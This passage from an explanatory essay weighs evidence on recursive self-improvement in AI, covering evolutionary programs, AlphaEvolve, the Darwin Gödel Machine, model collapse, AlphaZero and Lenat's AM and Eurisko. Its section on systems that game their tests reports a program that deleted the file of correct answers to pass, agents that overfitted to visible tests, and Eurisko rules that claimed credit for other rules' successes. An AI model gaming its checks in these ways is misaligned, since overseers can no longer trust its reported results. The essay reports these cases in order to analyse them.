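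Their accounting is correct for the hundred ones, where the 89 bits come from the fitness function. But the theorem about searching for a search again assumes a random choice from all the possibilities, most of which are patternless. A programmer can also supply a fitness function without supplying the answer. To score sorting programs, she needs only a clock and a check that the program has put the list in order. She does not need to know merge sort, which the search still has to find.

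### Avida and the missing steps

Eric Holloway, who has written papers with Marks, makes a more practical objection in the same Mind Matters article. He compares evolution to a word game in which players change one letter at a time and must form a word at every step. CAT can become DOG through COT and COG, but TRANSMUTATION cannot become PERAMBULATION this way. If complex programs are like long words, mutation and selection will never reach them.

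Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami tested this in 2003 with Avida, a simulated world of programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time. The first program could only copy itself. The researchers gave extra computing time to programs that performed any of nine logical operations on pairs of numbers. The hardest, EQU, marks every position where two strings of bits agree. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which is much simpler. The simplest operations doubled a program's computing time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

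EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations, and EQU never evolved. EQU could still evolve when any one of the simpler operations went unrewarded, so no single intermediate step was essential. The researchers traced a lineage mutation by mutation and found one change that was harmful when it happened but that EQU later depended on.

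So Holloway is right that evolution needs working intermediate steps, but a complex function can have them, and there may be many routes to it. Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert replied that the programmers supplied information by rewarding simpler operations. That is true, and the populations without those rewards show how much that information mattered. But rewarding simple logic is much easier than writing the program for EQU, and the researchers did not specify how any of the operations should work.

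Avida also has a limit. Once a program performs all nine operations, it can only get faster at them or at copying itself. Designers of "open-ended" digital worlds have tried to avoid such a limit by setting no fixed goal. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, from around 1990, self-copying programs competed for memory and computing time. Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying instructions, and then programs evolved that resisted the parasites. After that, Tierra stopped producing novelty, as later worlds of this kind have too. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues compared several such worlds with the fossil record and found continuing growth in adaptive activity only in the fossils.

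This is a problem for Hall's hope that programmers could adapt whatever technique kept biological evolution going. One explanation is that these worlds are far too simple and small. An Avida population in the 2003 experiment had only 3,600 members. Another explanation is that the programs lack something that organisms have, such as limbs and tissues that adjust to one another when a single gene changes. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

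### Why programmers did not evolve software

On 1 April 2016, Yampolskiy posted a joke announcement on social media that Google was laying off programmers because software would now improve itself by evolution. Several journalists asked him for interviews. He then tried to find out why the joke was not true, and published his answer in 2018.

Yampolskiy counted a program as nontrivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, and looked for any that had evolved from scratch without human help. He found none. The field's best-known successes were optimisations, in which evolution tuned a design within a framework that people had supplied. One project took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took more than six million. Yampolskiy also argued that if long runs kept producing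 new complexity, scientists would never switch them off, but that nobody was running them for as long as possible.

Yampolskiy considered several explanations. He thought it unlikely that thousands of researchers had all programmed the algorithm wrongly. Code may be more brittle than DNA, since a random change usually breaks it. A fitness function for a complex program must cover everything the program should do, and may be as hard to write as the program itself. Yampolskiy finally blamed the amount of computation required. That limit applies to random mutation as people were then using it, and he left open whether a better source of changes could avoid it.

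### Language models as the source of changes

A language model trained on human code can propose changes a programmer might try, and most of the resulting programs at least run. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses this ability. Its Gemini models rewrite the better programs found so far, automatic evaluators run and score the results, and an evolutionary procedure selects the programs to give the models next. The programs change during a run, while the models, evaluators and procedure stay fixed.

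Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method of 1969. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no cost for these runs, but the company reports that one kind of optimisation now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

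AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small loop in which a system speeds up the production of its own successor. Given these figures, the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would save no more than that. Faster training is also different from a greater ability to improve, and the announcement includes no test of whether AlphaEvolve got better at finding programs.

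A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its next AI chips, and that the system had found better cache-management rules in two days instead of months. These are the company's own claims. People still do much of the work of deciding what counts as better. The user typically supplies the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the "fitness function". According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

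A rising score also gives little idea of what has evolved. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar systems. Most of the 100 attempts in a typical run did not contribute to the final program, which was usually only four to six changes away from the first. The most common kind of change was adjusting a number, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to help. Language models make much better mutations than chance does, but about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run.

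### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve works on other programs, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own code. It replaces the proofs that the original Gödel machine requires with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeats the following steps:

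1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Only the agent's code changes. The language models' weights, the rules for choosing parents, the step that proposes features and the test problems stay fixed.

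After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent's new features included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best. A human-designed agent using the same language model scored 51% on the same problems, so the system had roughly matched human designers. The improvements also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 59.5% with the evolved code and 19% with the original.

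As in Avida, the best agent's lineage included setbacks. Two of its ancestors scored worse than their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, they made less progress, because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

It is less clear whether the agents became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume that they did, because rewriting an agent is a programming task. In a control run, the original agent made all the changes to its descendants, and the gains soon tapered off. This supports the assumption, but the control run cost about $10,000, less than the full run, so some of the full system's advantage may have come from more computing power.

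### Measuring the ability to improve

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same lead author's next project, tested this more directly by letting the system rewrite both the part that does the tasks and the procedure that proposes and makes its changes. The main experiments kept the language model's weights, the method of choosing parents and the evaluation fixed. On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the old one's. Its score also rose from 0 to 0.71 at predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers, and from 0.06 to 0.37 at writing reward functions for training a simulated robot.

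The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improving procedure and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The median gains, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Improving procedure | Starting grader | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | Evolved on other tasks | 0.10 |
| Evolved on other tasks | Original | 0.62 |
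| Evolved on other tasks | Evolved on other tasks | 0.63 |

This is close to the swap test described earlier, because the runs in the first and third rows started from the same grader and had the same number of attempts. Nearly all the benefit came from the improving procedure, which had acquired a memory for lessons from earlier rounds and a tool for tracking which changes had worked. One note in its memory recorded that an earlier correction had gone too far, so the agent was now accepting 94% of papers. Agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task, even after the researchers had adapted that system by hand to the earlier tasks.

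The result is good evidence that a program can become better at improving programs, but the size of the gain is misleading. The original grader scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the 0.62 came from fixing that. The advantage also faded when the improving procedure was free to keep changing. Systems that began with evolved agents improved faster at first, but after 200 rounds they reached 0.64 and systems that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

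*FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) changes part of what *Hyperagents* mostly left fixed. Its editable instructions determine how to test candidates, which ones to keep and when to stop. The system raised scores on four benchmarks by an average of 13.6 points. When applied to fresh agents, the evolved instructions produced scores 6.9 points higher than the original instructions did. This is again evidence of a better improver, but it does not show that the next improvement will be as large.

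Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, but the systems use different language models, so the scores can't be used to compare their methods of self-modification. One of these successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), so it favors agents that lead to good successors even if their own scores are poor. Costs have fallen too. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the first stage of a run cost between $23 and $650, depending on the language model, though the tasks also differ from those in the $22,000 run.

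### Evolving a model's training

None of these systems changes the weights of the language model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. It starts with a 30-billion-parameter model. In each round, eight AI agents edit the training data and code, train their own versions of the model and report the results. Another agent then rewrites the research plan for the next round. The starting model, the basic training code, the evaluation and the rules for revising the plan stay fixed.

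Over four rounds, the score on a public competition's reasoning puzzles rose from 0.80 to 0.86, with gains of 0.02 in each of the first two rounds and about 0.01 in each of the last two. The best human entry had 0.87, and the system ranked 8th out of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The process took several weeks on clusters of high-end chips, and the paper gives no cost in dollars.

Every round started from the original model, and only the plan and the list of lessons carried over. An earlier design had let specialised agents build on one another's unfinished work, but random variation accumulated and made it impossible to tell which changes had helped. So the process improved a model and revised its own research plan, but it did not test whether the later plan was better at improving models than the earlier one.

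### Systems that game their tests

Evolving programs often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Simulated creatures have exploited errors in the simulated physics to move faster, and a program once passed a test by deleting the file that contained the correct answers. In Lenat's Eurisko, an early self-modifying program, some rules similarly received credit for other rules' successes.

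The newer systems have a milder form of the same weakness. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the problems examined. On one problem, a program that had improved on the visible test lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden one. Holloway bases a general objection on this tendency, arguing that a program that optimises any fixed score will find tricks instead of fundamental insights, and that only humans are known to supply such insights.

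In the third round of A-Evolve-Training, the agents raised an internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by training the model on one weak type of puzzle, but the competition score rose by only 0.01. The planning agent concluded that the internal score had become misleading. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the competition score. The internal score then fell to 0.89, and the competition score rose to 0.86.

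Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because nobody told the system to distrust its own test, but they had already written fixed rules that gave priority to the competition score and instructed the planning agent to watch for a gap between the two scores. The agent could notice the problem only because it had an outside score to compare with its own. It also used the public competition score to choose its next experiments, so some of the final gain may be overfitting to that score. In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement is strongest where a formal verifier can check the results and weakest where a system has to rely on its own assessment.

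## Can a model improve without new information from outside?

The evolving programs described so far all had an outside score to guide them. A model that trains only on its own output, in a closed training loop, has nothing to guide it, so it is the closest thing in software to a machine without fuel. It does not improve, and it usually gets worse. This is some of the best evidence the critics of RSI have, but a little outside guidance can change the result. For example, a program given only the rules of chess can teach itself to play better than any human.

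The popular form of the criticism compares self-training to photocopying. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the software consultant Heusser (2026) points out that a copy of a copy of a copy eventually loses the quality of the original. He asks how a model could decide whether its output is correct with no humans involved, and thinks the photocopy problem returns if the model uses other tools or generates its own checks. He may be right about checks the model generates, since they can share its mistakes. But a compiler or a proof checker isn't a copy of the model, so it doesn't have to make the same mistakes.

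### Model collapse

The early evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In this decline, which they called "model collapse", rare things disappear first, and the output of later generations stops resembling the original data altogether.

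A normal distribution, the bell curve, is enough to show why. Suppose a "model" of people's heights consists of only a mean and a standard deviation, which measures the spread. Each generation does the following:

1. Draw ten heights at random from the current curve.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those ten heights.
3. Discard the old curve and use these two numbers for the new one.

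With n draws, the new variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

σ²ₜ₊₁ = [(x₁ − μₜ₊₁)² + … + (xₙ − μₜ₊₁)²] / (n − 1)

where the x's are the heights drawn and μₜ₊₁ is their mean. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that the expected standard deviation shrinks towards zero at least as fast as aᵗ, for some number a below one. For ten draws, a is about 0.973. The spread therefore halves on average after 25 generations, and only about 6% of it is left after 100. By then the model describes a population in which almost everyone is the same height. The mean also drifts, because nothing pulls it back towards the true value.

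This is surprising because the formula gives the right variance on average. Its overestimates and underestimates cancel when added, but over many generations they multiply. If one generation overestimates the variance by 50% and the next underestimates it by 50%, the result is 1.5 × 0.5, or 75% of the original. Larger samples slow the process but don't stop it. With 1,000 draws per generation, the spread takes about 2,800 generations to halve.

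Words can disappear in the same way. If a model uses a word once per 10,000 words on average, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A successor that learned only from a sample without the word might never use it, and later generations that learned only from their predecessors could not recover it.

Biologists call this process genetic drift. In a small population where every animal is equally likely to breed, gene variants disappear by chance. Model collapse is like evolution with copying but no selection, so evolution's success is no reason to expect this kind of loop to improve a model.

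### Keeping some real data

Model collapse depends heavily on discarding old data. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in the bell-curve example, the variance still shrinks to zero if successive generations draw 10, 20, 30, 40 heights and so on. It stays above zero only if the sample size grows faster than that, for instance by doubling each generation. But if each generation keeps all the earlier data and adds to them, a steady supply of new samples is enough to keep the variance from collapsing.

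A model can avoid collapse without improving. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a model that keeps all its data and can't distinguish real data from generated data. Suppose it starts with 100 real heights. However much generated data it adds, the expected squared error of its estimated mean never exceeds twice the error at the start. But if all the later data are generated, the error never falls to zero.

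With some new real data, it can. Let rₜ be the share of real data in the batch added in round t, and wₜ the batch's share of all the data collected so far. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the model converges on the true distribution exactly when the sum

r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + …

grows without limit. If the batches are equally large, wₜ shrinks roughly like 1/t. A fixed 1% of real data is then enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and so is 1% of it. The share of real data can even shrink to zero, if it does so slowly. A share that falls like 1/ln t works, but one that falls like 1/t doesn't.

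However, the model may take a very long time to get there. If less than half of each batch is generated, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error of the mean, as it would with purely real data. If 90% is generated, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator on different mixtures of real and generated data.

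In their paper on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result that seems to contradict this. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny fraction of generated data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows. But their generated data came from a source whose accuracy stayed the same, whereas the generator in Turgeman and Tirer's model becomes more accurate as real data arrive.

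Filtering the generated data also helps. In another 2024 paper, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained models on two kinds of generated data, news summaries and solutions to mathematical problems. Selecting the better outputs prevented collapse, even when the selector made mistakes.

When models learn from data generated by earlier models, the data can sometimes become more orderly, even without a filter. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simplified neural networks trained this way, which can settle on a dataset with a regular structure instead of degrading. But regular data aren't necessarily more accurate. A model trained on a version of English in which every past tense ended in "-ed" would learn a more regular language, but it would produce "goed" instead of "went".

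### Zenil's argument

The computer scientist Hector Zenil, of King's College London, turned model collapse into a general argument against an intelligence explosion. In its first version, Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn by matching the probabilities in their training data.
2. In each round, the training data are a mixture, with a share a of real data and a share 1 − a of the model's own output.
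3. Recursive self-improvement requires autonomy, so a must shrink towards zero.
4. When a is zero, a model that copied itself perfectly would stay exactly the same. A real model learns from a finite sample, so it loses variety and its errors accumulate.
5. The model also can't recover lost facts about the world from its own output, because of the data processing inequality.
6. Therefore self-training can't lead to an intelligence explosion without a lasting signal from outside.

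The fourth step is the main one, and it is sound for the loop it describes. Nothing in that loop would make the model better, because it learns only to imitate itself. To avoid this, Zenil proposes combining language models with "symbolic" methods, which search for a short program that could have generated the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, such a search might find the rule "list the even numbers", which predicts 10 and 12. The system can then test that prediction.

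The third step is the weakest. A system can be autonomous and still collect data, just as a scientist can work without supervision and still run experiments. Zenil accepts this in the revised version of his paper, where he writes that a highly autonomous system might continuously seek external evidence, and that greater ability could help it design better experiments and so obtain better evidence. Improvement could plausibly lead to further improvement in this way, and the argument does not rule it out.

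Turgeman and Tirer's result shows that a shrinking share of real data doesn't guarantee collapse either. Zenil's equations describe a model that learns from a fresh mixture of data each time, while Turgeman and Tirer's model keeps the old data.

In the first version, Zenil also claimed that symbolic methods are exempt from the data processing inequality. No method is exempt, and in the revised version he writes that these methods are "not exceptions to information conservation". Their advantage is that they use computing time to find explanations that a system can test. Zenil no longer insists on a separate symbolic component, since a neural network that learned to build and test such explanations would also satisfy his requirement. The remaining conclusion is that a self-improving system needs a test whose result its own beliefs don't determine.

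He supports this with a small experiment. The task was to identify which of 11,250 simple rules was producing a sequence of zeros and ones, given the first eight digits. The program then went through 14 rounds, adding one digit to its evidence in each. He tried three ways of supplying the digits, with 48 different rules:

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Rules identified |
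|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true digit where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%. In all three cases, the rule the program chose fit all the evidence it had accepted, so this consistency did not show whether the program was improving.

The result is hardly surprising. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes up to about 13.5 bits of information, and the second and third programs received up to 14 more bits. The first received none, like the program that had only half of the safe's code. The experiment therefore tests whether a program can learn *facts* without being told them, not whether it can become more skilled without new facts.

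In another experiment, Zenil fixed the evidence at 16 digits and let the program search through longer and longer candidate rules. Its accuracy on later digits reached 75% when it searched up to the longest rules and gave equal weight to every rule that fitted the 16 digits. A small language model trained on the same digits stayed at 54%. More computing therefore improved the predictions without new data, although Zenil had supplied the list of possible rules, which included the right one.

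### Schaul's closed system

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a system with no inputs or outputs. Inside it is an agent that learns, and outside is an observer who judges the agent's performance but can't tell it anything. He argues that the agent can master any ability the observer wants, on three conditions:

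- **Feedback.** Something inside the system must tell the agent how well it is doing, and must go on agreeing with the observer's judgement.
- **Coverage.** The agent must keep generating experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Resources.** There must be enough computing power, memory and time.

Schaul calls the process "Socratic learning" when the agent's inputs and outputs are both language. He asks readers to picture a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates and his disciples, who talk undisturbed for thousands of years.

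His main example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The agent writes proofs, and a proof checker inside the system verifies them. The agent gets one point for each new proof of a statement on a given list. It can also invent and prove intermediate results, which it stores and uses in later proofs. It might then prove more and more statements on the list and eventually the Riemann hypothesis, at which point the observer would switch it off.

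Zenil would say this system isn't closed, because the proof checker can reject what the agent believes. Schaul calls it closed because the checker was part of the system from the beginning. They draw the boundary in different places, but both think a model can improve with a sound proof checker and not by only imitating itself.

Outside mathematics, Schaul's feedback condition is hard to meet, and he says no current method of training language models satisfies it. Predicting the next word doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. Human preferences do, but they come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate those preferences could be part of the system, but the agent would probably learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

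Self-criticism has the same problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often make their reasoning worse. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation by nine models in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. The models seem to have moved the drafts towards their own way of writing instead of correcting the errors.

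Schaul suggests replacing the single all-purpose judge with many "language games", such as debates, negotiations and puzzles, each with rules and a score that a program could calculate. No game would have to match the observer's wishes perfectly, because another part of the system could drop unhelpful games. The difficulty then lies in choosing the games, and Schaul admits that nobody knows whether a system could choose well on its own.

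"Any ability" is also too broad if it includes knowing facts. Philosophers sealed in a room since the time of Socrates might have discovered calculus, but they could not have found out that Jupiter has moons. Schaul's coverage condition technically excludes such cases, since the philosophers could never get the necessary experience. For abilities that depend on reasoning from known rules, his argument seems right in principle, but he doesn't estimate how much computing this would take, because he sets the third condition aside.

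### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a working example of a system that meets all three conditions. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that it had mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying a single human game. Apart from the rules, it had only a general learning method and a neural network with random weights. It learned in a loop:

1. For any position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
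2. A search program uses these suggestions to explore about 800 possible continuations. It usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The network trains to predict both the moves that the search chose and the result of the game.

After this training, the network's first choice is closer to the move that previously took 800 explorations to find. The next search starts from better suggestions, so it finds even better moves. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155 and losing 6.

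AlphaZero trained on its own output, as a collapsing model does, but its search improved on the network's choices, and the rules of the game determined which choices led to wins. The rules never changed, so the network could not make the test easier. Varied play against itself gave it a wide range of positions to learn from, because its opponent grew stronger as it did.

### When checking is easier than producing

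Chess is a special case, but many other tasks also have answers that are easier to check than to find. Multiplying 59 by 61 is quicker than finding the factors of 3,599. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but the solution takes only a minute to check. A computer can check a proof line by line, or run a program to see whether it works.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in every 1,000 attempts. Unless something checks its answers, the successes can't be separated from the failures. A verifier lets the model make 1,000 attempts at each problem, keep the answers that pass, and train on those. If it then succeeds once in every ten attempts, it has used computing time to become better at solving these problems.

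Zenil's account of filtering shows why this doesn't lead to collapse. Let P(x) be the probability that the model produces answer x, and let w(x) be 1 if a filter keeps the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The filtered training data then follow the distribution

P_w(x) = w(x)P(x) / Z

where Z is the share of answers that pass. The model is now imitating P_w instead of itself. If 30% of its answers to a question are right and the filter is perfect, every answer in the new training data is right. Without the filter, 30% would be right in the next round too.

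A proof checker's verdicts, like the factors of 3,599, add no information in the strict sense, but they save the model computing time. But the method fails completely if the model never produces a correct answer, because nothing passes the filter.

### A model that sets its own problems

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and elsewhere introduced in 2025, extends this method to a language model that writes its own exercises. The model proposes a short computer program and an input. A code executor, which is software that runs programs, calculates the output. The model then tries one of three kinds of problem:

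- predicting the output from the program and the input
- finding an input that produces a given output
- writing the program from examples of inputs and outputs

The executor checks each answer and accepts any correct one. If a program adds up the squares of a list of numbers and the output is 50, both [1, 7] and [5, 5] are correct inputs. The model earns points for solving problems and for proposing good ones. It earns nothing for proposing a problem that it always or never solves, and otherwise earns more for harder problems. This keeps the problems near the limit of what the model can do.

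The system raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on mathematics and programming benchmarks by about 10 percentage points. The resulting model scored slightly higher than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. The gain was about 6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13 for one with 14 billion.

The name "Absolute Zero" is a little misleading, because the "zero" refers only to the exercises. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Unlike AlphaZero, which began by playing at random, it could already program, so the training may have brought out abilities it already had.

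### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether this is generally true of reinforcement learning with a verifier, which is how companies train models to reason. Some think the training adds abilities, while others think it only makes a model more reliable at what the "base model", the version before this training, could already do. Zhang and colleagues say that a similar question about models that improve themselves while in use is contested.

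The usual test is to give a model k attempts at each problem and count the problems that it solves at least once. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance over k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it always solves A and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 5.5%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only A.

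In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes existing solutions more likely and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Later that year Aayush Karan and Yilun Du at Harvard came close to the results of reinforcement learning, and sometimes exceeded them, without training the model. They used extra computation to pick out answers to which the base model assigned especially high probability.

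One objection is that base models may be guessing some answers correctly by luck. Every answer in one of the standard mathematics competitions is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning to be correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts.

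Other researchers found that training let models solve tasks on which the base model never succeeded. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model on a wide range of problems for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the base model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. In another 2025 experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model went on to solve problems that combined more than two. It did not learn this when it practised only single operations, or when it imitated correct solutions instead.

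Some evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics. Zenil measured how strongly published models favour short rules when they predict sequences of digits, on a scale where 0 means as strongly as an ideal predictor and 1 means not at all. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.06, and the version further trained for reasoning scored 0.11. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.14 and 0.20. The further training hardly changed this preference, but both models were already close to the ideal, and predicting digits is weak evidence of whether a model has learned to solve new problems.

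Part of the disagreement is about what "can" means, as it was with Yampolskiy's attempted proof that programs can't improve. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write a proof of any provable theorem. In that sense, no training adds an ability, and neither does a university education. If having an ability means succeeding within a reasonable number of attempts, reinforcement learning clearly adds abilities.

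The experiments also seem less contradictory once one considers how hard the training problems were. In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue at Carnegie Mellon trained models on artificial problems, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen before. Easy problems only made the models more reliable. Reinforcement learning extended their range only when it used problems slightly beyond what they could already do, which is the difficulty that Absolute Zero's scoring rule aims for. It is still unknown whether a model can keep finding such problems for itself long after its human-written training data have stopped helping.

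### Which loops are closed?

All of these systems need electricity and computing time. Otherwise they differ in what tells them whether their output is any good, and in when that arrives:

| Loop | What came from outside before it started | What judges its output | What still comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trains on its own unfiltered output | The original training data | Nothing | Nothing |
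| A model trains on a mixture of real and generated data | The original training data | Nothing directly, but the real data correct its errors | Real data |
| Schaul's theorem prover | The axioms, the proof checker and a list of statements | The proof checker | Nothing |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game and the learning method | The rules | Nothing |
| Absolute Zero | A model trained on human text and code, and a programming language | The code executor | Nothing |
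| Reinforcement learning on problems that people wrote | A trained model | An answer key or a set of tests | New problems, if people supply them |

If the "self" is only the model, only the first loop is closed. In the others, real data or a verifier can contradict the model, and that contradiction is the external signal.

But one can also draw the boundary around the whole computer. AlphaZero is then sealed from the moment it starts, yet it progresses from random moves to beating one of the world's strongest chess programs. The conservation argument implies that this is impossible. The rules of chess did come from outside, but AlphaZero had all of them at the beginning, when it played terribly. A sealed computer could not discover a change in the rules, however, so if chess players agreed to let pawns move backwards, AlphaZero would keep getting better at the old game.

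## Do past failures point to an undiscovered law?

The track-record argument is that researchers have tried for decades to build programs that keep improving themselves, and every such program has stalled. According to Hall, the failures people cite most often are AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. Hall finds this ironic because these programs came closer than any others to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

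### AM runs out of short definitions

AM, a program Lenat wrote in the mid-1970s, explored mathematics. It started with some basic ideas about finite sets, along with 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next and what to keep. One heuristic, for example, was to define the overlap between two concepts as a new concept when some but not all examples of one were also examples of the other.

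AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. A "set of sets" was a set whose elements were all sets. AM invented concepts by altering these tests. For example, it replaced "set" with "list" to get lists of lists. It arrived at numbers by treating all lists of the same length as equal, and went on to addition, multiplication and prime numbers. It also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that, it found less and less of interest.

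At first Lenat thought AM had stalled because it could invent concepts but not heuristics, so it was exploring number theory with rules meant for sets. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and Brown put more weight on how AM represented its concepts. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp definition often yields another sensible concept. But AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to definitions that long rarely made sense. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat thought it was something of a fluke that AM had worked at all.

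After partly rebuilding both programs, Haase gave another explanation in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He argued that a discovery program stops unless it can build further concepts from its new ones. AM's route to numbers failed this test. The heuristic responsible, which AM used only once, replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so that any list of four things became T, T, T, T. Lenat recognised these strings as numbers and named them. But the heuristic worked by detecting simple changes to the structure of lists, and its output had no structure left to detect.

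### Eurisko edits its own rules

If AM stalled because it lacked new heuristics, the obvious remedy was a program that could discover them. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) proposed using heuristics to guide the search for more heuristics, which is recursive self-improvement on a small scale. Eurisko therefore treated each heuristic as another concept to examine and change.

For years Eurisko's results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, and either could be more than a page of code, so almost every change ruined the heuristic. Lenat gradually divided the code among dozens of labelled slots, such as one for what to print at the end. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to produce useful heuristics.

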